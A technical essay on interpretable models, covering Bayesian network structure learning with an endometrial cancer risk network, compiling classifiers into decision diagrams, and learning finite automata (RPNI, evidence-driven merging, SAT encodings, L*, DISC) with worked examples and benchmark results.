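Constraint-based learners test for independence instead. In the disease example, the learner would find that the blood test and the scan are related, but not among patients with the same disease status. It therefore draws no line between them and connects each to the disease. According to *Learning Bayesian Networks with the bnlearn R Package* (2009), the learner first finds the lines without their directions, then the colliders, then any other directions needed to avoid a cycle.

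Scutari (2018), in *Who Learns Better Bayesian Network Structures*, compared constraint-based and score-based algorithms using the same statistical criterion for both. The constraint-based algorithms were often less accurate and seldom faster. Hybrid algorithms, which combine the two approaches, were neither faster nor more accurate than the constraint-based ones.

### A network for endometrial cancer

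Surgeons treating cancer of the lining of the womb must decide whether to remove lymph nodes as well, which helps only some patients and often causes lasting harm. In *Preoperative risk stratification in endometrial cancer (ENDORISK) by a Bayesian network model*, Reijnen, Gogou and colleagues (2020) used data from 763 patients at ten European hospitals to build a network that estimates the risk that the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. The network has nine predictors available before surgery, such as tumour grade and four protein markers. It also contains the outcomes and three variables known only after surgery, including how deeply the tumour has grown into the muscle of the womb.

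Experts drew a first version of the network. The researchers then ran two score-based searches on 500 resampled versions of the data and considered including only connections with a strength above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 215 patients had values for all the predictors, so they estimated the missing values.

With no findings entered, the network estimates the risk of spread at 8.6 per cent. For a patient with a grade 2 tumour, abnormal cells in the cervical smear, the marker L1CAM and a raised level of the blood marker CA-125, the estimate is 77.7 per cent. In a separate group of 446 Norwegian patients, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.82, meaning that the network gave a randomly chosen patient with spread a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it 82 per cent of the time. It achieved this even though 88 per cent of these patients had no CA-125 value and, this time,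 missing values were not filled in.

The network estimated a risk below 5 per cent for 249 of the Norwegian patients, four of whom had spread. Reijnen and colleagues call this a false-negative rate of 1.6 per cent. The rate is 7.7 per cent by the more usual definition, which divides by the 52 patients with spread.

Studies of other patients supported this result. Grube, Reijnen and colleagues (2022), in *Improved preoperative risk stratification in endometrial carcinoma patients*, applied the network to 247 patients in Tübingen and found an AUC of 0.85 for spread, but only 0.70 for five-year survival. Lombaers, Vrede and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a Personalized Risk Model for Lymph Node Metastasis*, report an AUC of 0.81 for spread across the validation studies, compared with 0.62 for tumour grade alone.

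This is a small network by most standards, but nobody could simulate it at the bedside, because a hand calculation would have to sum the products for every combination of values of the variables unknown before surgery. A doctor can still read the structure and the meaning of each table. This kind of readability is closer to Lipton's decomposability than to his simulatability.

### Arrows that are not causes

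Reijnen and colleagues write that the direction of the arrows represents causality, so a reader may take the arrow from muscle invasion to lymph node spread to mean that the first causes the second. In a caption, they write more cautiously that arrows can often have a causal meaning. This arrow is plausible because the experts wanted the structure to follow the natural course of the disease. That justification comes from medical knowledge, and the search algorithms could not have supplied it.

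In the disease example, reversing the arrow from the disease to the blood test produces a chain from the blood test to the disease to the scan. In the recalculated tables, the blood test is positive with probability 27 per cent, and the probability of illness is 33 per cent after a positive test and 1.4 per cent after a negative one. The scan's table is unchanged. The probability of illness with two positive tests is still 0.27 × 0.333 × 0.8 = 0.072, and every other combination also keeps its probability. The new graph therefore fits any dataset exactly as well as the old one, but reading its arrows as causes would imply that the blood test result affects whether a person is ill.

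Both graphs have the same lines and no colliders, so they encode the same independences. In general, two graphs do so exactly when they have the same lines and the same colliders whose two parents are not directly connected. *Learning Bayesian Networks with the bnlearn R Package* notes that the usual scores give such graphs the same value. A greedy search may therefore return either, depending on where it started. *Effective and efficient structure learning with pruning and model averaging strategies* (2021) describes how greedy equivalence search avoids this arbitrary choice by searching over classes of equivalent graphs. The algorithm's output leaves a line without an arrowhead where the data cannot determine its direction.

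Even when the data determine an arrow's direction, the arrow is causal only under further assumptions. The network must include every common cause of any two of its variables, since otherwise the learner may draw an arrow between two effects of an unmeasured cause. Each variable must be independent of everything except its effects once its direct causes are known. The independences in the data must come from the network's structure, not from effects that happen to cancel out, and the way patients entered the dataset must not have created associations between variables. These assumptions are strong for hospital records and can't be fully verified from the data.

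Background knowledge can determine some of the remaining arrow directions. *The Impact of Missing Data on Causal Discovery* (2023), which studies 763 patients from the same European cancer network, assigns most variables to numbered tiers before learning but leaves lymph node spread without a tier. Tiers are a standard way to rule out arrows from later variables to earlier ones.

An experiment gives more direct evidence. If someone contaminates blood samples so that the test always comes out positive, the patients' probability of illness stays at 10 per cent. The original graph predicts this, because forcing a variable to a value removes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The reversed graph predicts 33 per cent. So two networks that give the same probabilities for every observed patient can give different ones for an intervention, which matters when a doctor wants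 to know what a treatment would change. Schwalbe and Finzel count models that "allow for tracing causal relationships" as interpretable, but a Bayesian network learned from observations does not meet that description just because it has arrows.

### Turning a network into a decision diagram

The probability tables of a Bayesian network classifier don't readily show why it outputs yes or no. Finding out which inputs get a yes may require running the calculation for every combination of features. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, which dates from 2003, Chan and Darwiche (2012) showed how to convert a naive Bayes classifier into an ordered decision diagram that makes exactly the same decisions. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) extended the method to tree-shaped networks with hidden variables in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*.

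Their example is a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions with a 30 per cent prior probability of admission and a threshold of 50 per cent. It is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The odds start at 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43, each feature multiplies them by a factor from its table, and the answer is yes if the final odds are 1 or more.

| Feature | Factor if yes | Factor if no |
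|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 9.6 | 0.044 |
| Good grades | 8.8 | 0.034 |
| First-time applicant | 3.5 | 0.38 |
| Passed entrance exam | 2.7 | 0.71 |

The compiler grows a decision tree one feature at a time and merges branches whenever the remaining features would lead to the same decisions. After "work experience, poor grades" the odds are 0.139, and after "no work experience, good grades" they are 0.168. The last two features can multiply the odds by 9.3 if both are yes, but by at most 2.5 otherwise. From either starting point, the applicant therefore needs both. The same is true for any odds from 0.107 up to 0.405, so the two branches can share their remaining nodes:

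| Node | Next if no | Next if yes |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience (start) | grades A | grades B |
| Grades A | reject | first-time applicant |
| Grades B | first-time applicant | admit |
| First-time applicant | reject | exam |
| Exam | reject | admit |

The classifier admits everyone with both work experience and good grades, and rejects everyone with neither. It admits those with just one of the two only if they are first-time applicants who passed the exam. Few people would guess this rule from the tables. The merge is safer than many merges in learned decision graphs because the merged branches are provably equivalent.

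The diagram also shows that the probabilities in the tables need not be very precise. By Chan and Darwiche's method, the prior probability of admission could be anywhere between about 25 and 51 per cent without changing any decision. In their example, a classifier that detects pregnancy from three tests, the prior is 87 per cent and could vary between 68.4 and 97.0 per cent without changing any decision.

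Larger diagrams are too big for people to read, but software can analyze them. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. It was 91.0 per cent accurate, and its diagram had 630 nodes, not far below Chan and Darwiche's upper bound of 774. A program can count the inputs that get a yes in one pass through the diagram (32,256 of 65,536 here). It can also check efficiently whether changing a feature from no to yes ever changes the decision from yes to no, as it does in this classifier. Huang and colleagues proved that if a classifier is a decision graph, a program can find, in polynomial time, a minimal set of features that guarantees a given decision.

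The drawback is that the conversion is NP-hard, even for naive Bayes. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2019), in *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs*, presented a compiler for general networks. *Bayesian Network Models of Causal Interventions in Healthcare Decision Making* (2022) reports using the team's software on a published network for lymph node spread in endometrial cancer, after selecting the features that affected the risk most. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced a faster method that also handles more than two classes. It solved 492 of 554 test problems within four hours each, while the earlier compiler solved 166. Its output is a circuit of "and" and "or" operations instead of a diagram. For four problems with 22 yes/no features each, and so more than four million possible inputs, the circuits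 had between 5 and 2,894 nodes.

A compiled diagram is a surrogate guaranteed to reproduce the network's decisions with 100 per cent fidelity, but it does not preserve the probabilities behind them. Applicants with admission probabilities of 56 per cent and 99.7 per cent both end at "admit". The diagram also needs a value for every feature it tests, so a doctor whose patient has no CA-125 result would have to go back to the network or compile a new diagram without that feature.

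## How an automaton is learned from labelled sequences

A program that learns an automaton from labelled sequences gets some words that the automaton should accept and some that it should reject, and it must return a DFA that classifies all of them correctly. To do this, it must decide which states to merge. A compiler that turns a Bayesian network into a decision diagram makes a similar choice with much more information, because it can prove that two branches lead to the same decisions before it merges them.

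Finding a DFA consistent with the labelled sequences is easy, because one can always be built to accept exactly the words labelled as accepted. But that DFA only reproduces the list, so learners look for a consistent DFA with as few states as possible. Heule and Verwer, in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, justify this by Occam's razor, arguing that the simplest automaton that fits the examples is the most likely to have generated them. A small automaton is also easier to read, so minimizing states helps both prediction and readability.

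### A state is a class of beginnings

Two prefixes u and v are equivalent for a language if, for every continuation w, the words uw and vw are either both in the language or both outside it. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in the late 1950s, a language is regular exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest DFA for the language has one state per class.

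If an automaton is in the same state after u and after v, it must treat any given continuation the same way after both, so beginnings from different classes need different states. One state per class is enough, because equivalent beginnings stay equivalent when the same letter is added to both. Each letter therefore leads from each class to exactly one class, possibly itself.

For the words with an even number of a's, the empty beginning, b and aa are in one class, and a and ab are in the other. Björklund, Björklund and Martens, in *Learning Algorithms*, give a less obvious example, the words over {a, b} whose second-to-last letter is b. This language has four classes, which contain the empty beginning, b, ba and bb respectively. A beginning's class depends on which of its last two letters are b's, since either may be the second-to-last letter of the whole word.

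By the theorem, a numbered state in a learned automaton should mean "from here on, the same things can happen". The theorem also shows why learning is hard. A sample can prove that two beginnings differ, because one continuation that is labelled differently after each of them is enough. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) calls such states "apart" and the continuation a witness. But no finite sample can prove that two beginnings are equivalent, since there are infinitely many continuations to check, so every merge a learner makes is a guess that no witness exists.

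### State merging, step by step

Suppose the accepted words are b, aa, bb and aba, and the rejected words are a, ab and ba. The learner first builds a prefix tree, which has one node for every distinct beginning:

| Node | Label | Child on a | Child on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | a | b |
| a | rejected | aa | ab |
| b | accepted | ba | bb |
| aa | accepted | none | none |
| ab | rejected | aba | none |
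| ba | rejected | none | none |
| bb | accepted | none | none |
| aba | accepted | none | none |

It then tries to merge nodes. A merged node keeps all the edges of both originals. If two edges with the same letter now leave it, the automaton is no longer deterministic, so the learner must merge their targets too, and then perhaps the targets' children. If an accepted node would join a rejected one anywhere in this process, the whole merge fails and the learner undoes it. Taking shorter beginnings first, and alphabetical order among those of equal length, the run goes like this:

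1. Merge a with the start. The edge for a now loops at the start, so aa must join the merged node as well. But a is rejected and aa is accepted. The merge fails, and a becomes a second state.
2. Merge b with the start. The edge for b now loops, so bb joins the start, and ba joins a. The labels agree, since b and bb are both accepted and a and ba are both rejected. The merge succeeds, and the start is now an accepting state.
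3. Merge aa with the start. Both are accepting and aa has no children, so this succeeds. The edge for a now leads from state a back to the start.
4. Merge ab with the start. This fails because ab is rejected.
5. Merge ab with a. Both are rejected. The child aba has to join aa, which is now part of the start, and both are accepting. The merge succeeds, and the edge for b loops at state a.

No other nodes are left. The start is the state "even so far", a is "odd so far", and the four edges match those of the even-number automaton from the beginning. Seven words of at most three letters were enough to learn a rule that classifies every word correctly, including the empty word, which was not in the sample.

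The automaton generalises through its loops. Hammerschmidt and colleagues explain that a prefix tree has no cycles and can accept only finitely many words, while a merge can create a cycle, which lets the automaton accept infinitely many. They add that one can analyse what individual training samples contribute to the final model. Here, for instance, the loop on b at "odd so far" is based only on the words ab and aba.

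### RPNI and its guarantee

The run above follows RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm that José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. Implementations usually track progress with colours, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes. Finished states are red, their unfinished children are blue, and everything below is white. The algorithm only tries to merge blue nodes with red ones, and a blue node that can't be merged with any red state turns red. *AALpy*, an open software library for learning automata, uses the same scheme because it leaves fewer pairs to check, according to *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025).

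*Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* summarises RPNI's guarantees. RPNI always returns a DFA consistent with the sample, in polynomial time. Every regular language also has a "characteristic" sample whose size is polynomial in the size of the language's smallest DFA. If the training data include this sample, RPNI returns that smallest DFA, even if the data also contain other correctly labelled words. The seven words above are a characteristic sample for the even-number language.

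Nobody can tell from the data alone whether they include a characteristic sample. Suppose the learner had received only four of the seven words, b and bb as accepted and a and ba as rejected. Without aa to prevent it, the learner merges a with the start, which makes the start a rejecting state. It then tries to merge b with the start, which would be correct, but the merge fails because b is accepted. The finished automaton has two states and accepts the words that end in b. It labels all four training words correctly and no smaller automaton does, so a reader would find nothing wrong with it.

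Real samples can fall short in this way. Soubki and Heinz (2023) found that state-merging algorithms did worse than the theory suggests on MLRegTest, a benchmark of regular languages, and they highlighted the length of its shortest training words. If a sample has no short words, the nodes near the root, which RPNI merges first, have no labels.

### Merging by evidence

In the four-word example, merging a with the start compared no labels. Merging b with the start would have compared two pairs, b with bb and a with ba, and both would have agreed. Rodney Price proposed counting these agreements and always carrying out the valid merge with the highest count. On the four words, this learner merges b with the start first, because that merge scores 2 and merging a with the start scores 0. The start becomes accepting, so a conflicts with it and stays separate, which gives the correct two states.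 The edges that leave "odd so far" are undefined, because no word in the sample continues after its first a.

Price used this method, evidence-driven state merging, to become one of two winners of a competition in 1997. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, describe the contest and some later experiments. The targets were random automata over two letters with about 64 to 512 states, and the training words were random too. A problem counted as solved if the learner labelled at least 99 per cent of 1,800 new words correctly. Afterwards the organisers ran the new method and an older one, which merges in a fixed order, on 100 fresh problems of each kind. Some of the median error rates were:

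| States in the target | Training words | Fixed order | Evidence-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,478 | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 2,499 | 42% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 1,521 | 48% | 48% |
| 512 | 60,000 | 45% | 0.04% |
| 512 | 32,500 | 50% | 50% |

Guessing gives an error of 50 per cent, so a typical run either finds nearly the whole automaton or learns nothing useful. With 512 states, halving the data is enough to change the first outcome to the second. Lang and colleagues attribute this to a snowball effect. Each merge constrains later ones, and a wrong merge adds wrong constraints, which block correct merges and permit more wrong ones.

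This is also why a few more comparisons at the start help so much. Suppose each comparison has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge. A wrong merge then survives ten comparisons about once in a thousand times. A learner that uses the red and blue colours needs at most 65 merges to build a 64-state automaton over two letters, so if every merge has passed ten comparisons, the chance that all of them are right is about 93 per cent. In the three competition problems with 64 states, the best first merges had scores of 19, 13 and 5. The calculation predicts success on the first two and failure on the third, and this is what happened. (The other winner, Hugues Juillé, later solved the third by searching over the first few merges.)

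The order of steps matters just as much. Juillé's version first turns red every blue node that cannot be merged with any red state, and only then starts merging, so it has many possible merges to choose from. With 2,500 training words, its median error was 0.4 per cent, but this rose to 39 per cent when the organisers reversed the two steps.

A surprisingly large automaton is a reason to suspect an early mistake in the run. On 1,000 problems with 2,000 training words each, one version of the evidence-driven method solved 379 and another solved 311, while running both and keeping the smaller automaton solved 423. A small automaton can also be wrong, as the four-word example shows.

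*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* still calls evidence-driven merging the state of the art for learning DFAs from a fixed sample.

### One wrong label

All these methods trust every label. Suppose someone records bb as rejected in the seven-word sample. Merging b with the start now fails, because bb would have to join b, and merging b with a fails as before. So b becomes a third state, and the run ends with this automaton:

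| State | Next state on a | Next state on b | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | a | b | yes |
| a | start | a | no |
| b | a | a | yes |

Only the b edge leaving state b is wrong. It should lead to an accepting state. When a run uses this edge, "even" and "odd" are swapped, and the error lasts until the run uses the edge again. The automaton rejects bb and bbb and accepts bba. It correctly classifies about 51 per cent of random 20-letter words.

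An exact search for the smallest automaton would not help, because no two-state automaton fits the altered sample. The learner must be able to ignore some labels, as some methods based on mixed-integer programming can.

### Finding the smallest automaton

State merging does not guarantee the smallest consistent DFA, although *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) notes that RPNI's automata are often small in practice. In 1978, E. Mark Gold showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some DFA with at most a given number of states fits given lists of accepted and rejected words. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore find the smallest consistent DFA in polynomial time for every sample.

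*Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) proves this for two-letter alphabets by encoding a logical formula as a sample. The automaton must accept the empty word and the word of k a's, and reject all nonempty words of fewer a's. This forces its k states into a ring, with the letter a leading from each to the next, so only the edges for b remain to be chosen. The sample also contains words labelled so that the edges for b can fit them only if they encode a solution to the formula. Finding the automaton is then as hard as solving the formula.

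Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1989 that even finding an automaton within a polynomial factor of the smallest size is NP-hard. Gold's result does not contradict RPNI's guarantee, because it concerns arbitrary samples, while the guarantee applies only to samples that contain the right words. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Jānis Bārzdiņš had already shown that finding the smallest automaton is easy when the sample contains every word up to a certain length.

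Hard problems can still be solvable at moderate sizes. Heule and Verwer (2010), in *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers*, turned the task into a colouring problem for a SAT solver. (The colours here have nothing to do with red and blue nodes.) Each colour stands for one state of the automaton, and the solver must give every node of the prefix tree one of k colours under two rules:

- An accepted node and a rejected node never have the same colour.
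- If two nodes have the same colour, their children on the same letter have the same colour too.

In the seven-word example, one colour is too few because a and aa have different labels and so need different colours. With two colours, the start cannot have the same colour as a, because the second rule would then give their children on the letter a, which are a and aa, the same colour. The start must therefore have the same colour as aa, and the remaining colours follow. The start, b, aa, bb and aba have one colour, and a, ab and ba have the other. The even-number automaton is therefore the only two-state DFA that fits these words.

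The second rule, written out directly, needs conditions for every pair of nodes and every pair of colours. Heule and Verwer avoid this by adding variables that record whether letter a leads from colour i to colour j. The conditions then compare each node with these variables instead of with every other node. With k colours, the number of conditions grows with k² times the number of nodes, rather than k² times the square of the number of nodes. For 20 states and a tree of 10,000 nodes, this means roughly four million conditions instead of 40 billion.

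To find the smallest k, the program looks for a large group of nodes that all conflict with each other. As *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) explains, the search starts with as many colours as this group has nodes and adds one at a time until the solver succeeds. Each failure proves that no automaton of that size fits the sample. A reader can therefore be certain that the drawing has no superfluous states, which state merging can't guarantee.

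### How large the exact methods can go

Exact methods can currently handle automata with up to roughly 20 states, though the limit depends on the sample. Laumen and colleagues tested a new method on 1,900 problems made from random automata with 4 to 23 states. The method looks up the labels of selected words, instead of loading the whole sample into the solver, and uses the solver to find an automaton that fits the labels seen so far. It solved 1,805 of the problems within 200 seconds each, and Heule and Verwer's encoding had solved all of those with 4 to 21 states. The encoding becomes unmanageable for much larger targets. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) mentions cases with hundreds of colours and more than 100 million conditions.

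State merging can find automata with 500 states, given enough data. But a method limited to smaller automata may be enough for people who want to read the result, since a drawing with more than 20 states is probably hard to follow.

Some languages that need many states are combinations of simpler languages, and a learner can look for these parts. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) searches for several small DFAs that all accept each word labelled "accept", with at least one rejecting each word labelled "reject". For words with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, this could return two automata of two states each in place of one with four. In general, the single automaton may need as many states as the product of the parts' sizes. To simplify the solver's task, the method first compresses the prefix tree into a smaller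 automaton with three outputs, "accept", "reject" and "unknown".

Large alphabets cause a different problem, because the words in the sample seldom pass through the same edges. In the 2010 StaMinA competition, which imitated the behaviour of software, the targets had about 50 states and up to 50 letters. With 50 letters and the smallest training sets, ordinary evidence-driven merging labelled 52 per cent of the new words correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Heule and Verwer won with 95 per cent. Their program merges states by evidence until the remaining problem is small enough for a SAT solver to solve exactly. They also replaced the evidence score with one better suited to software, which favours merging states whose possible next events overlap. When data were scarce, they ran the procedure several times with some randomness and combined the resulting automata by vote. Voting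 improves accuracy but makes the classifier harder to read, because it can no longer be drawn as a single automaton.

### Learning by asking

Gold's hardness result assumes that the learner has to work with the words it is given. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed that the problem becomes easy if the learner may ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a word is in the language. In an equivalence query, it presents an automaton and asks whether it is correct. If not, the teacher must return a counterexample, which is a word that the automaton labels wrongly.

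Angluin's algorithm, L\*, writes the answers in an observation table. The rows are beginnings, the columns are continuations, and each cell records whether the beginning followed by the continuation is in the language. Beginnings with equal rows count as the same state, which is the Myhill–Nerode theorem applied to the continuations tried so far. L\* proposes an automaton only when the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if appending any letter to a state's beginning gives a row that some state already has. It is consistent if any two beginnings with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter is appended to both.

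For the even-number language, L\* first queries the empty word, a and b, and the answers are yes, no and yes. The row for a differs from the row for the empty word, so a becomes a second state. L\* then queries aa and ab, and the answers are yes and no. Both rows match existing ones, and the table is closed and consistent. The resulting automaton is correct, so L\* finishes after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

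The language of words whose second-to-last letter is b takes more work. The empty word, a and b are all outside it, so L\* first proposes a single state that rejects everything. Suppose the teacher replies with the counterexample ba. L\* adds b and ba as beginnings. Now the empty beginning and b have equal rows, but after one more a they differ, because a is outside the language and ba is in it. The table is inconsistent, and L\* repairs it by adding a as a second column. This gives bb a row that no state has yet, so bb becomes the fourth state:

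| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by a | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no | 1 |
| b | no | yes | 2 |
| ba | yes | no | 3 |
| bb | yes | yes | 4 |
| a | no | no | 1 |
| baa | no | no | 1 |
| bab | no | yes | 2 |
| bba | yes | no | 3 |
| bbb | yes | yes | 4 |

The first four rows define the states and the rest supply the missing edges. For example, bab has the same row as state 2, so the letter b leads from state 3 (ba) to state 2. The teacher accepts this automaton after a total of 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries. Every wrong proposal leads to at least one new state, so L\* never makes more equivalence queries than the smallest DFA has states. The columns also give the reader a short test that separates any two states.

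A teacher is often hard to find. If the target is a program or a trained neural network, the learner can answer membership queries by running it. One example of such active learning is the printer controller, described by Hammerschmidt and colleagues, in which engineers spotted deadlocks. Equivalence queries are harder because no finite set of tests can rule out a difference unless one knows an upper limit on the number of states. With a fixed set of old records, nobody can say what label an unrecorded word would have had. The method of Laumen and colleagues therefore accepts "don't know" as an answer, which brings back the hard search for a smallest automaton and so requires a solver. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) adapt L\* to robots by looking up the answers in recorded demonstrations and treating similar histories as the same state.

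### Edges that carry conditions

A DFA needs an edge for every letter in every state. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (Habermehl and Loulergue, 2026) gives the example of UTF-16 text, which needs 65,536 edges per state. If the letters are numbers without an upper limit, no finite drawing is possible. A symbolic automaton has conditions on its edges instead of letters. One in the paper reads sequences of natural numbers and accepts those with an odd number of entries below 100. It has two states. A number below 100 switches the state, and any other number leaves it unchanged. It has the same shape as the even-number automaton, with "below 100" in place of a and "100 or more" in place of b.

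State merging alone cannot learn these conditions, because a number that does not appear in the sample would have no edge to follow. The algorithm of Habermehl and Loulergue therefore starts with edges that admit every number, so the automaton at first distinguishes words only by their length. If the one-number word 20 is accepted and 300 is rejected, the state after one number would have to be both accepting and rejecting, so the algorithm splits the edge into two ranges with separate targets. It combines these splits with the usual merging of blue and red states. Habermehl and Loulergue prove that the algorithm finds the right automaton in polynomial time from any correctly labelled sample that includes a characteristic sample, whose size grows with the square of the automaton's size. The proof covers conditions that are ranges on an ordered scale. For conditions that combine several yes/no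 properties, no efficient learner with such a guarantee exists unless P = NP.

Conditions make a large alphabet readable, but the learner has to guess their boundaries. In the example with 20 and 300, any boundary from 21 to 300 fits the sample. The label "below 150" looks exact, so a reader may think the data revealed that number, when it is only one of many that fit. A learner also chose the ranges from the data in the wind speed automaton that Hammerschmidt and colleagues mention, so those ranges call for the same caution.

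Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, take the conditions from a program's code, so the boundaries don't have to be guessed. Their machines also produce outputs, which are formulas such as "twice the input". In one example with four states, the conditions test whether an integer is positive, whether it is even, and whether it lies between −10 and 10. Together these divide the integers into eight classes. One suitable integer from each class can represent the whole class, so an L\*-type learner can work with an alphabet of eight letters, and the result provably holds for every integer. The method requires all the program's branching conditions and output formulas in advance, along with an upper limit on the number of states, so it suits software whose code can be analysed but not a classifier that has to be learned from records alone.

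## Automata as sequence classifiers

A single wrong label gave the even-number automaton an extra state, and real records contain far more noise, because sensors misfire and people change their minds halfway. Shvo and colleagues therefore built DISC (Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Sequence Classification, 2021), which can leave some training traces misclassified and adds a penalty for every edge.

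Their running example is an office building. An agent starts at office A, office B or the exit E and takes a shortest route through the hallways H1, H2 and H3 to a goal, which may be an office, the exit, the coffee machine or one of two restrooms. An observer records the places the agent passes and has to name the goal as early as possible. DISC learned this automaton for the goal "coffee":

| State | Edges to other states | Accepting |
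|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | H2 or H3 to q₃, restroom to q₁, coffee to q₂ | no |
| q₃ | H1 or H2 to q₀, A or B to q₁ | no |
| q₁ | none | no |
| q₂ | none | yes |

The automaton stays in its current state on any other symbol. If the agent goes from B through H2 and H1 to the coffee machine, the automaton stays in q₀ on B, moves to q₃ on H2, returns to q₀ on H1, and ends in the accepting state q₂ at the coffee machine.

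### How DISC learns an automaton

DISC learns one DFA per class, which should accept the traces of that class and reject all others. It first puts all training traces into a prefix tree and counts how many positive traces (those of the class) and negative traces (all others) pass through each node. Each trace's contribution is divided by its length, so that long traces do not dominate. For example, if b and aa are positive and ab is negative, the counts are:

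| Node | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| root | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| aa | 0.5 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0.5 |

The error at a node is the negative count if the automaton accepts there and the positive count if it rejects. No automaton can have a total error below 1 here, since the root adds at least 0.5 and node a adds 0.5 whether the automaton accepts or rejects. Because the total includes every node, not only the ends of traces, the best automaton accepts as soon as most traces with the same beginning belong to the class. For example, DISC's automaton for the exit accepts once the agent reaches H3, unless the agent started at the exit.

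A mixed-integer program then assigns a state to every node of the tree, under these constraints:

- Every node has exactly one state, and the root has the start state.
- Every state has exactly one next state for each symbol.
- If a node has state q and its child on some symbol has state r, the edge for that symbol leads from q to r.
- Two states, one accepting and one rejecting, are absorbing, which means that all their edges lead back to themselves.

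The user sets the maximum number of states, which was 5 or 10 in the experiments. With 10 states, 50 symbols and 1,000 tree nodes, the program has about 15,000 yes/no variables and 100,000 constraints. The number of constraints grows at the same rate as in Heule and Verwer's encoding, but the solver has to find the best compromise instead of any automaton that fits. The objective to be minimised is

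prediction error + λ₁ × (edges between different states) + λ₂ × (tree nodes outside the absorbing states).

The first penalty stops the automaton from growing to fit noise. A trace contributes a total of about 1 to the counts along its path, so at λ₁ = 3 adding an edge is worthwhile only if it removes errors equivalent to about three whole traces. DISC can give more weight to rare classes, which changes this figure. The second penalty encourages the use of absorbing states. Once a run reaches one, later symbols cannot change the classification, however noisy they are.

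### From separate verdicts to class probabilities

The automata for different classes know nothing of each other, so two may accept the same trace, or all may reject it. DISC combines their verdicts with Bayes' rule. For each class c, it calculates

P(c) × P(verdict of c's automaton | true class is c) ÷ P(verdict of c's automaton | true class is another)

and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. It estimates the probabilities on the right from validation data, which it did not use to learn the automata. Take an invented case with three classes:

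| Class | Prior | Verdict | How often for its own class | How often for other classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | accept | 90% | 10% | 64% |
| Y | 30% | accept | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Z | 50% | reject | 20% | 90% | 4% |

X wins although it has the lowest prior, because its automaton seldom accepts traces of other classes.

The rule assumes, as a naive Bayes classifier does, that the verdicts are independent once the true class is known. It also assumes that an automaton is equally likely to accept a trace from any class other than its own. Related malware families probably violate the second assumption, since the automaton for one family is more likely to accept traces from a close relative than from an unrelated family. Shvo and colleagues considered relaxing this assumption, but that would have meant estimating many more probabilities from little data.

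The combined classifier is also harder to read than any one of its automata. In one of the experiments below, DISC sorted traces into 11 classes with automata that averaged 8.8 states and 37 edges. To check a decision completely, a reader would have to run the trace through all 11 automata, which have about 97 states and 410 edges in total, and then apply Bayes' rule.

### Accuracy on six datasets

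The experiments used three datasets about recognising goals or activities and three about recognising who or what produced a trace:

- Crystal Island comes from an educational game in which school students investigate an illness. The label is the next sub-goal that the player completes.
- ALFRED contains the steps that a planning program generated for seven kinds of household task in a virtual home.
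- MIT-AR contains two weeks of signals from sensors on drawers, refrigerators and other objects in a real home. The labels are 14 activities, such as washing dishes.
- StarCraft contains the moves of 11 scripted players in a strategy game.
- BootCompleted and BatteryLow contain system calls by Android malware after the phone starts up or its battery runs low. The label is the malware family.

The main competitor was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a recurrent neural network designed to retain information over long sequences. Another was a hidden Markov model (HMM), which assumes that unobserved states produce the symbols with certain probabilities. There were also two n-gram models. The 1-gram model ignores the order of the symbols, and the 2-gram model considers only the previous symbol. The last competitor was a DFA learner without DISC's penalties. The table gives the percentage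 of complete traces that each method classified correctly, averaged over 30 runs.

| Dataset | Traces | Average length | DISC | LSTM | HMM | 1-gram | 2-gram | Plain DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island | 893 | 53 | 78 | 87 | 57 | 69 | 57 | 46 |
| StarCraft | 3,872 | 15 | 43 | 44 | 38 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| ALFRED | 2,520 | 8 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| MIT-AR | 283 | 9 | 57 | 56 | 45 | 66 | 55 | 36 |
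| BootCompleted | 477 | 206 | 59 | 65 | 54 | 46 | 55 | 69 |
| BatteryLow | 283 | 216 | 60 | 70 | 52 | 35 | 54 | 73 |

DISC matches the LSTM on the three datasets with short traces, trails it by 6 to 10 points on the three with long traces, and beats the HMM on every dataset. Shvo and colleagues claim no advantage over the LSTM, but their description of DISC as close to it on "most" datasets is generous.

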